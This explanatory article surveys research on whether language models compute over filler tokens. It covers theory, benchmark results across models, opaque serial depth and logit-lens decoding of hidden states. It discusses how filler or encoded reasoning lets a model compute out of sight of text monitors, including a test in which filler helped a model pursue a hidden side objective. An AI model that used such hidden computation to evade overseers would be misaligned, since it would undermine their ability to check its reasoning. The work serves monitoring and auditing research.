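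Most written reasoning has a less regular layout, because people decide on each step in light of the previous one. To imitate this, the researchers wrote a second kind of solution to 3SUM, which goes through the triples and checks the second digits only if the first digits sum to zero. Suppose that A is now (1,5) and the other three inputs are unchanged. The first digits of A, B and C sum to 10, so the solution checks their second digits. These sum to 12, so the triple fails. The next two triples fail on the first digit, so their second digits aren't checked. The last triple, B, C and D, passes both checks.

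Here, the contents of a position depend on the results of earlier checks. Position alone no longer determines what to compute, so the model cannot run this procedure at all the dots at once.

Pfau and colleagues trained nine models on a mixture of these step-by-step solutions and dots. Eight of them did no better with dots than models that answered immediately. The ninth, on lists of ten, scored above 95%, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it seems to have made little use of them. The problem was the same as before and had a solution that uses dots, but the models didn't find it from step-by-step demonstrations.

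Even the successful models had a good deal of help. They received extra information about positions, and they received each input as a ready-made vector instead of a string of ordinary digit tokens. Lists of ordinary tokens would have to be about √(2d) times as long to show the same gap, according to the researchers' formula, where d is the number of digits per input. For three digits, a list of 12 would grow to about 29.

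### Parallel work and serial work

3SUM suits computation over dots because it is parallel, meaning a model can work on its parts at the same time and combine the results at the end. In a serial problem, each part depends on the result of an earlier one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on both kinds of problem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

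One of the parallel problems was to add a list of numbers modulo 7. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer, so a model can process them all at once. The serial problem is like working out where one cup in a row of five ends up after a list of instructions, each of which rearranges all five cups. Order matters here because each instruction acts on the arrangement left by the previous one.

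A model could take a shortcut in tracking the cups by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 4 rounds for 16 instructions and 10 for 1,024. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and theorists widely believe that no method can track the cups in a fixed number of rounds.

Without written steps, the models in this experiment mostly placed the cups correctly about 20% of the time, the same as guessing. With written steps they did well. Li and colleagues also trained the models to predict the arrangement after each instruction without reading their predictions back in. This gave them the same guidance as written steps, but they still failed. The benefit therefore came from reading the results back in rather than from the extra guidance during training.

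Li and colleagues explain that writing down a result resets its depth to zero, because the model reads it back in at the bottom layer and can use every layer for the next few instructions. A dot also enters at the bottom layer, but it can't carry a result there because it is the same token whatever the model has computed.

### The class TC0

Theorists express this limit with a class of problems called TC0. Roughly, a problem is in TC0 if enough processors working in parallel can solve it in a fixed number of steps, however long the input is. The formal definition uses circuits of simple gates, including "majority" gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of layers must stay the same as the input grows, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³.

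A transformer resembles such a circuit because it has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions in each layer at once. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0 if its arithmetic precision grows slowly with input length.

Pfau and colleagues point out that the proof still works when dots follow the input. Suppose a circuit with n³ gates can reproduce what a transformer does with n tokens. Adding n² dots makes the text about n² tokens long, so the circuit needs about (n²)³ = n⁶ gates. This is still a fixed power of n, and the number of layers hasn't changed, so the problem is still in TC0.

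Earlier researchers suspected that dots let a transformer solve more of the problems in TC0, but could not say how many more. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a slightly idealized transformer with enough dots can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. In their construction, each dot stands for one combination of input positions, so a question about k positions at once takes n^k dots for an input of length n. For 3SUM, this construction would use about n³ dots, whereas the pair-sum method needs only about n².

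Transformers can probably solve more problems with written tokens than with dots. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a transformer whose chain of thought can grow as any fixed power of the input's length can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. Nearly everyone expects P to be larger than TC0, but the survey lists this as an open question, so the advantage of written tokens over dots depends partly on an unproved belief.

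The chain of thought also has to be long enough. The 2023 paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows that transformers gain little when the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It suggests that many serial problems need about as many steps as the input has tokens.

### How much the limit rules out

The post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* says that filler makes a model's layers bigger, whereas a chain of thought adds layers. Its author once drew a stronger conclusion from the dots result and now takes it as evidence against long secret reasoning. That conclusion seems fair for a plan in which each step depends on the previous one, but it does not apply to encoded reasoning, whose tokens carry results forward as plain words do.

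Dots can still help with some serial problems. A comment on the post gives the example of a step that normally takes many layers but takes only three when the model can spread the work over extra positions, which leaves more layers for further steps. According to the post, a model can also sometimes start a step before the previous one is finished by preparing for every possible result. If the first step has ten possible results, the model can work out the second step for all ten in parallel and discard nine. This takes a lot of computation when there are many possible results or many steps.

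The limit also concerns how problems grow, so we can infer little from it about any one problem of modest size. Some of the largest models have more than 100 layers, enough for a fair number of hidden steps before they write anything. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a looped transformer with dots can solve problems thought to lie outside TC0, such as whether a network contains a route between two points, if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length. With a fixed number of loops, the model gains some depth but remains within TC0.

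Dots do not necessarily help a model learn a problem that is in TC0. Deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s is in TC0, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that dots did not help a transformer learn this for longer strings. The paper also proves that a transformer whose attention heads each look at only one position would need a number of dots that grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length, while a written chain would need only about as many tokens as the string has digits. The proof does not cover the models people use, because ordinary attention can average over many positions.

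### Models that never trained on dots

Pfau and colleagues trained their models only on these two artificial problems, with solutions laid out to suit dots. The models' success shows that a transformer can learn to compute over filler, but neither that success nor the difficulty of learning shows whether a model trained on ordinary text will do so. Pfau and colleagues thought this would depend on how often parallel problems come up in natural language and whether ordinary text demonstrates parallel ways of solving them. They considered the large models of early 2024 unlikely to benefit from filler.

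Brauer and colleagues and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) have since found that larger models did better with filler than without it, although nobody had trained them to use it. Training on solutions tailored to dots is therefore not always necessary. The 2024 experiments cannot explain how the larger models acquired this ability, or show whether they divide up the work in a similar way to the small models. The TC0 argument also applies to any of the larger models with a fixed number of layers, because it depends on the architecture, not the training.

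## Large models that answer better after meaningless tokens

Rows of dots did not help Anthropic's model in 2023, and small transformers learned to use them only with tailored training. Sachan, then at Redwood Research, tested other large models that year and mostly found no benefit.

Sachan asked each model to write filler, such as the numbers up to 20 or part of the alphabet, before answering. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better on mathematics tasks and often got the filler wrong, for example by skipping a number. The GPT-3 models did no better on BIG-Bench Hard questions, even when Sachan measured the probability they gave to the right answer, which should detect smaller effects than accuracy. Sachan later thought those questions were a poor choice because many of them require sequential steps.

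GPT-4 was a partial exception. Filler raised its accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a slightly different prompt gave a similar result. Filler produced no clear gain on three other mathematics tasks. When Greenblatt tested GPT-4 on other problems two years later, filler made no difference, and nobody has adequately explained the earlier gain.

### The same test on newer models

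Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, from December 2025, reports clear gains for many newer models. In each prompt, Greenblatt told the model to answer immediately with only a number, and explained that filler after the problem would give it extra space to process the problem. The problem came next, then a count from 1 to 300. The model first saw ten other problems in this same layout, with their correct answers. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with the word "Answer:", which left little room for written reasoning. For the others, he put that word at the end of the prompt.

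The main test set had 907 mostly easy competition problems. One asks how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (the answer is 105). Greenblatt assembled the set himself because Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorized answers from better-known sets. It scored 80% to 90% on those without any reasoning, and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

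Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on the new set from 45% to 51%. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well as counting. The gain was larger on generated arithmetic problems with six to eight numbers, where counting to 100 raised the score from 46.8% to 58.7%. More filler was not always better, since counting to 1,000 raised it only to 55.5%.

Giving the problem several times also helped. One possible reason is that every word in the second copy can draw on the whole problem. These are some of the results for the competition problems:

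| Model | Problem once, no filler (%) | Count to 300 (%) | Problem five times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

The models that did best without filler tended to gain most from it, while repetition also helped some weaker models. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with repetition. That is weak evidence given how many models Greenblatt compared, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 20.9% to 26.1% is hard to attribute to chance. Both models date from 2024, so models probably had this ability for more than a year before anyone reported it.

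In one exception, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repetition raised it to 68.3%. Users cannot turn off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. The drop may therefore be due more to answers that included reasoning than to worse arithmetic.

Greenblatt could not tell whether filler tokens help with anything besides arithmetic. They also helped on word problems, but a model might fail those because of the arithmetic, even when a person would find that the easy part.

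### Questions that chain facts together

Greenblatt's next experiment relied much less on arithmetic. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), models had to chain facts without writing out intermediate steps. A two-fact question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). A three-fact question asks for the birth year of the actress who won the Best Actress Oscar for a film released in the year equal to 1900 plus gold's atomic number (1900 + 79 = 1979, so Sally Field, born in 1946).

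| Model | Facts to chain | No filler (%) | Count to 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Missing knowledge explains little of the failure, at least for Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7% of the individual facts and correctly answered 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

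The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because the model might sometimes have produced reasoning that the service didn't return. Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. He had capped responses at 20 tokens, which would leave little room for hidden reasoning, and the near-chance scores on four facts are also evidence against it.

Leo Gao predicted in January 2023 that models would keep struggling to combine facts in this way. One of his test questions asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never answered correctly.

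Filler helps with such serial questions, which is a little surprising. The failure on four facts fits Greenblatt's view that filler can help a model do more within the limit set by its layers but cannot remove that limit. Models did better when they only had to recall several numbers and add them, which they can do partly in parallel, though the difference was smaller than he expected.

### Does filler only change how a model reads the prompt?

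Small changes to a prompt can shift a model's accuracy, so the filler might be acting as a cue. A commenter on Greenblatt's first post suggested that the model might take the unusual prompt as a sign that the right answer was expected. In response, Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 on four versions of the prompt. Its accuracy was 45.2% with the ordinary prompt and no filler.

| What the prompt said about the filler | Filler present? | Accuracy (%) |
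|---|---|---|
| It gives extra space to process the problem | Yes | 51.1 |
| Nothing | Yes | 50.4 |
| It consists of "distractor tokens" | Yes | 51.1 |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | No | 45.8 |

These results rule out the announcement as the cause, at least for this model on these problems. Announcing filler without supplying it had almost no effect, and calling the filler a distraction did not hurt performance. But the tokens themselves could still act as a cue. In all three versions with filler, the long count also puts more distance between the question and the answer and gives the model something else to attend to.

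Moving the filler is a better check. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda repeated the word "pause" either before or after a multiplication problem. Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% with no filler, 73.4% with filler before the problem and 80.7% with filler after it. The prompt contains the same tokens in both positions, so their presence alone can't explain the difference between the last two scores. The open-weight models that Brauer and colleagues tested behaved the same way. The check isn't perfect, because moving the filler also changes how far the question is from the answer.

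Another experiment by Baherwani and colleagues supports the sceptics. They gave Qwen3 235B multiplication problems without worked examples, and counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model could not have used those positions to work on the problem, so the small gain must have come from something else, perhaps a change in where the model directed its attention.

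Filler probably works in more than one way. There is a good case that Opus 4.5 uses it for real computation, but a rise in accuracy alone doesn't establish that the same is true for another model or task.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, solving nested arithmetic problems and counting the variables in a piece of code. The filler was identical for every question, so it carried no information about any particular answer. Most of the leading models did too well on the code task for its results to be informative, so the comparison across models uses the other two tasks.

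Filler improved accuracy by up to 13 points. Using a count to 100 as filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 did not clearly gain on either. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve because it already scored 99.8% and 98.5% on the two tasks without filler.

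The largest reported gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. The interface did not let the researchers write the start of the model's reply, and the model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its responses when asked to produce filler. The researchers discarded those responses. The remaining ones may have been for easier problems, which would raise the score whether or not filler helped.

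If a model only needed extra positions, any kind of filler should help. Almost all of the 17 kinds helped Opus 4.5 and none harmed it, but Qwen3 235B was much more sensitive to the kind of filler. On multiplication, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when there were ten. The kinds that did the most harm without examples tended to help most with them. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from 90.6% to almost zero after lists of animals or fruits, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length.

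The researchers also tried to train Qwen3 235B to use filler better. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded only correct answers and let the model choose its own filler. On multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits within about 30 training steps. But it did only marginally better with filler than without, and no benefit from filler lasted into later testing. Fine-tuning on examples didn't produce a lasting benefit either.

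This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily strengthen the ability. But Qwen3 235B made little use of filler before this training, and Pfau and colleagues had already found that dots alone give a model very little to learn from. The same training might work on a model like Opus 4.5, which already benefits from filler.

In another test, filler made Opus 4.5 somewhat better at meeting a simple hidden objective alongside its main task, without making it less accurate on that task. The tasks were artificial, and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor in a realistic setting.

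### Tracking what models can do without writing

A monitor that reads text can't detect what a model computes over a row of numbers, but developers can estimate how much a model can do that way. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They tested the models on 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about scheming, without letting them reason in writing before answering.

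They express the result as a time horizon, the time a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time. They fit a curve of the model's success rate against human solving time and find where it crosses 50%. Some of the human times came from trials with people, but many were estimates by Claude Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The separate estimate suggests GPT-6 Astra is already well ahead of this trend, though that study used different tasks.

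Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction or work out whether it is being tested, but probably not to make long-term plans to gain power. They call their figures a lower bound because forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately is unnatural and may hurt its performance, and because a model could do more by encoding reasoning in innocent-looking text.

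Filler is another reason to treat such figures as a minimum. In Greenblatt's mathematics tests, repeating the problem lengthened the time horizon of capable models by a factor of about 1.3, and filler had about the same effect on the best of them. If that held for Ward's tasks, a three-minute horizon would become about four minutes. Developers could easily run the tests with and without filler and report the higher figure.

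### Measuring the longest unreadable chain of steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of the longest computation a model can do without going through readable text. It can be calculated from the model's design alone, whereas time horizons can be measured only after the model exists. The measure counts operations that must happen one after another. Each operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding up a long list takes several rounds. If several circuits could do the same computation, it uses the shallowest one of reasonable size.

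Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces a negative result with zero. All four work at once, so this takes 2 steps.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
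- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 9. Suppose the network runs three times, with each output becoming the next input. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if every output is a readable word, but it can reach 27 if the outputs are numbers that nobody can interpret.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues set out a standard for what counts as readable. Roughly, the model must have learned to produce the text by imitating human material, and its developers must not have added new symbols without a human meaning or trained it to use words as a container for hidden states. Redwood Research, where they work, gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

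depth ≈ layers × (4·log₂(hidden state size) + log₂(text length) + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. Take an invented model with 60 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, reading 1,024 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (52 + 10 + 17), or 4,740. Three changes to it have very different effects:

| Change | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| None | 4,740 |
| Add 300 filler tokens | 4,800 |
| Run all the layers twice for each token | 9,480 |
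| Feed hidden states back in for 300 steps instead of writing | 1.4 million |

Filler barely changes the depth, but reasoning in hidden states would change it enormously. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

The time horizon kept doubling over the same period, so models must have learned to do more with a similar depth. A low depth limits the length of a hidden chain of steps, but developers can't infer from it how much a model can achieve within that limit. Opaque serial depth also doesn't detect encoded reasoning. Under the Redwood standard, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if training has turned it to gibberish. Its creators chose this rule so that developers could calculate the depth before training starts.

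Looped models like the one described in press reports make such measurements more urgent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is unclear, but Redwood Research considers it plausible that greater depth contributes. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

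Even if the depth is modest today, it might increase later. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* describes the number of loops as a setting that a developer could easily increase, and quotes Greenblatt's remark that Pachocki's assurance about depth is consistent with such a setting.

The number of loops per token may also not be enough to bound a looped model's depth. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that, in some looped designs, a token on its first loop can read what earlier tokens stored on their last loop. Results could then travel from the top of the model back to the bottom without being written out as text, and a row of dots could support a long chain of dependent steps. Bounding the depth would require the developer to disclose which stored states each loop can read, as well as how many loops the model runs.

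## Reading intermediate results from the hidden states at filler tokens

A rise in accuracy after filler tokens doesn't show what a model does at those positions. To find out, Brauer and colleagues examined two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose questions with a known intermediate result, such as tungsten's atomic number, so that they could check whether it appears in the hidden states at the filler dots.

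### Four kinds of question

Each prompt has five worked examples followed by the question, filler and the word "Answer:". The examples use the same layout. The last two columns show accuracy without filler and with filler, in that order.

| Task | Example | Intermediate result | DeepSeek V3 (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54 → 72 | – |
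| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | Chandigarh | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | 2 × cad − 29, where cad = 2 × bec − 21 and bec = 50 | cad = 79 | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The equations require no outside knowledge. In the example, the model starts from 50 and has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables in the prompt. Kimi K2 did worse on these problems, so it received a slightly easier set.

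Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on equations but added only three percentage points on two-fact questions. The counting filler corrected the model's answers to 135 of the 1,500 two-fact questions, or 9%, so it must also have made many correct answers wrong to produce such a small net gain.

On one-fact questions, accuracy was about 10 points lower when the filler numbers or letters were scrambled than when they were in their usual order. Large models don't always benefit from filler. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on letter questions but nothing on addition.

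Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, improved on equations even when it wrote the filler itself. Its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. These figures cover the 71% of attempts in which it followed the format, which may not be representative of the questions.

### Attention from question to filler to answer

If a model uses the dots to work on the question, information must pass from the question to the dots and from the dots to the answer. Brauer and colleagues looked for this flow of information in DeepSeek V3's attention weights, which measure how much each position draws on each earlier one.

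Without filler, the position that produces the answer gives most of its attention to the instructions and worked examples. At layer 40 it gives 15.8% to the question. Adding filler dots lowers the question's share at that layer to 3–4%, and the dots receive 13% when there are ten of them and 18% when there are 100. In the middle layers, the dots give 5–12% of their attention to the question, and later dots also attend to earlier ones.

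So information can pass from the dots to the answer, but attention weights don't show what that information is. The dots are also right next to the answer and might attract some attention for that reason alone.

### What the logit lens shows at the dots

To see what the filler positions hold, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the model's final step to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

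p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales h, W is a fixed matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result may not be sensible, because the model itself applies W only after the last layer. The lens tends to work because each layer adds an update to the vector instead of replacing it, so a direction that stands for a word in the last layer often stands for something similar a few layers earlier. For instance, the 2020 post tested the lens on GPT-2, whose intermediate layers favoured words such as "enormous" after "GPT-3, an".

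The lens is less reliable in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example in which the lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

At most dots, the next token is just another dot, so a number that shows up there is not simply the model's next word. At each layer and position, Brauer and colleagues took the number with the highest probability and counted how often it was exactly the one they were looking for. These are the best results for two-fact questions with ten dots, among the 244 that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly:

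| Value | Where the lens found it most often | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First fact | Layer 50, at the label "Filler:" before the dots | 78.7 |
| Second fact | Layer 51, at one of the dots | 57.8 |
| Sum | Layer 59, where the model produces its answer | 88.5 |

When the model adds the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 would typically appear as the filler begins, 6 a little later, and 80 in the last layers just before the answer. Without filler, both facts appeared only weakly and in no clear order. The general pattern was the same in Kimi K2 as in DeepSeek V3, and it also held for longer rows of dots and for counting filler.

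The lens can also help explain wrong answers. When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact question wrong, both atomic numbers usually still appeared in the readings, but the sum was missing. After combining the readings from all the filler positions, the researchers found the sum among the top two numbers for 21.7% of correct answers and 2.0% of wrong ones. Some difference is expected, since a model that had computed the right sum would usually give it. The presence of the atomic numbers is more informative, because it shows that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. In questions about capital cities, by contrast, the city's name was itself harder to find when the answer was wrong.

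### The same problem with written working

Brauer and colleagues used the same method to compare filler with ordinary written reasoning. They averaged the lens readings over 500 systems of equations in each of three conditions: no filler, 25 dots, and written reasoning.

Without filler, all the steps appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With dots as filler, the steps followed the same order across layers but were spread over the filler positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Computation with filler therefore looks more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over extra positions, than a silent version of the written solution.

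Brauer and colleagues present this as a visual comparison on one task, not as proof that the model uses two different procedures. The comparison fits Sachan's argument in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) that filler adds parallel computation but not depth.

The comparison does not explain why filler nearly doubles accuracy if the steps and their order stay the same. One guess is that the model can attempt each step at many positions and draw on all of these attempts when it answers.

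### Swapping the stored states

A number can be present in the hidden states without affecting the answer. To test whether the model uses what it stores at the filler tokens, Brauer and colleagues replaced the KV cache entries for the filler in one question (the target) with those from another question (the donor). They changed nothing else in the target.

Suppose the target question is Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the donor question is the atomic number of oxygen plus 93 (101). If the filler held nothing specific to the question, the swap should not make 101 a more likely answer to the Mozart question. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

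The model gave the donor's answer in only 13% of cases, or 22% when it had got the donor question right and the target question wrong. The low rate makes sense because the model can still read the target question directly in the prompt when it answers. So the filler influences the answer but doesn't fully determine it.

Swaps also worked for equations, where the intermediate value comes from a calculation instead of memory. The donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but gave the donor's answer in only 6%, so most changes only disrupted the calculation.

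The most convincing swaps tested the lens and the stored states together. Brauer and colleagues paired two-fact questions with 50 dots that shared one element but differed in the other. The filler, including its label, took up 53 positions, and the lens often found the first fact at 12 of them. Swapping the stored states at all 53 positions raised the donor's answer by 70 places, swapping only those 12 raised it by 65, and swapping the other 41 raised it by 12. The second fact gave a similar result with 16 positions. Changing the stored states therefore changes the answer mostly at the positions where the lens finds a number.

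### Less tidy evidence from another model

Baherwani and colleagues studied the hidden states of Qwen3 235B as it counted the variables in short pieces of code. A list of animals helped much more as filler than a list of Fibonacci numbers. They trained probes to predict the answer from hidden states averaged over the whole filler. At layer 75, the probes were right 70% of the time with animals and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% by chance, so the hidden states held more information about the answer when the filler was more helpful.

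They also copied hidden states from the animal filler into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying them at layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, but copying a single position recovered nothing, so the benefit seems to depend on the filler as a whole. The result is weak evidence about where the computation happens, because copying states at the very bottom of the model is almost the same as swapping the words themselves, so high recovery there is expected.

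Qwen3 235B's small gain on multiplication remained when the filler tokens could not attend to the question, so information passing from the question through the filler to the answer can't explain that gain either.

### Decoding without knowing the answer

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which number to look for. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not, so Brauer and colleagues also built a decoder that needs no training and no correct answers. It has four stages:

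1. Record the hidden state at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the model, layers 30 to 60. From each token's probability, subtract that token's average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions. Keep the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position.
3. Add up each token's scores over all these layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
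4. Give the list to a language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

The subtraction removes tokens that score highly whatever the question. Suppose that at one dot "Answer" has a probability of 30% for every question, while "74" has 12% for the tungsten question and 1% on average. After the subtraction, "Answer" scores 0 and "74" scores 11 percentage points. When the filler consists of numbers, the subtraction may also remove numbers that matter to the calculation.

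One list that Brauer and colleagues published starts with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with the number 5 a little further down. The question was presumably about boron, element 5, and neptunium, element 93. The eighth entry is "Californ", and californium is element 98, the sum of 5 and 93.

The judge was either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither saw the question or the model's answer. The table shows how often the intermediate result was among a judge's top two guesses or, with no judge, among the top two tokens of the relevant type. For two-fact questions, both numbers had to be in the top two.

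| Task | Model | No judge (%) | Haiku (%) | Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

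The best judge recovered the intermediate results in 82% to 94% of cases, compared with 35% to 85% for the list alone. These rates cover only questions the models answered correctly. A correct second guess also counted as a success, except on two-fact questions. On one-fact questions, Sonnet's first guess was right 83.7% of the time.

When the decoder misses its target, it usually finds another number from the same calculation. On equations, it ranked the target, the value of cad or its equivalent, first in 55% of cases. In the remaining cases, the top-ranked number was the result of the next step 67% of the time, the final answer 14%, and an unrelated number 5%. An auditor would therefore learn which numbers the calculation involved, but not necessarily the role of each.

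*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem. Just before a model wrote the digit it was carrying in an addition, the five most likely tokens were all forms of the word "carry", while the digit ranked 82nd. The paper recommends treating such readings as candidates for what the model represents.

### What the judge contributes

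Sonnet more than doubled the success rate on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions. The gain might have come from reading the list well or from guessing based on prior knowledge of such tasks, so Brauer and colleagues ran three controls.

In one control, the judge received a list from a different question. Its success rate fell to about 1% or less on most tasks, which rules out guessing from the type of task alone.

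In another, they removed everything but the numbers. Sonnet's success rate on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, almost the same as with no judge. The judge evidently needs the element names and other words to pick out the right numbers. The equations contain only made-up variable names, which explains why neither judge improved on the list for them.

For the last control, Brauer and colleagues kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Sonnet's success rate fell to 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2. They conclude that Sonnet chooses among numbers already in the list rather than coming up with its own. That is mostly right, but when Sonnet still succeeded, it must have worked out the missing numbers, probably from the element names. Those names come from the model's hidden states, so this is still a form of decoding, but it depends on Sonnet's knowledge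 of chemistry.

### Decoding as a defence

Reading hidden states could give an overseer some idea of what a model computes when its text doesn't show it. Fang and Marks had already used the logit lens to translate reasoning in a cipher, where each word of the reasoning had a counterpart in the text, but filler dots don't correspond to particular words.

A real auditor would have some advantages over the judges in this study, because the auditor could show the judge the question and answer and say what to look for. For example, asking for a city raised the judges' success rates on capitals by up to 13 points.

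In other ways the test was easier than a real audit. Brauer and colleagues told the judge that the model had been doing a calculation and asked for exactly two numbers on two-fact questions, though they call this prompt neutral. The subtraction step also relied on hundreds of similar questions with the same layout, which someone with a single suspicious transcript would not have. Every question had an intermediate result to find, so the success rates don't show how often a judge would name one when the model had computed nothing.

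The decoder also needs full access to the hidden states, so only the developers could use it on closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that this model was among those that improved with filler.

A more sophisticated lens might find more. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes in how a model represents things from one layer to the next:

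p = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

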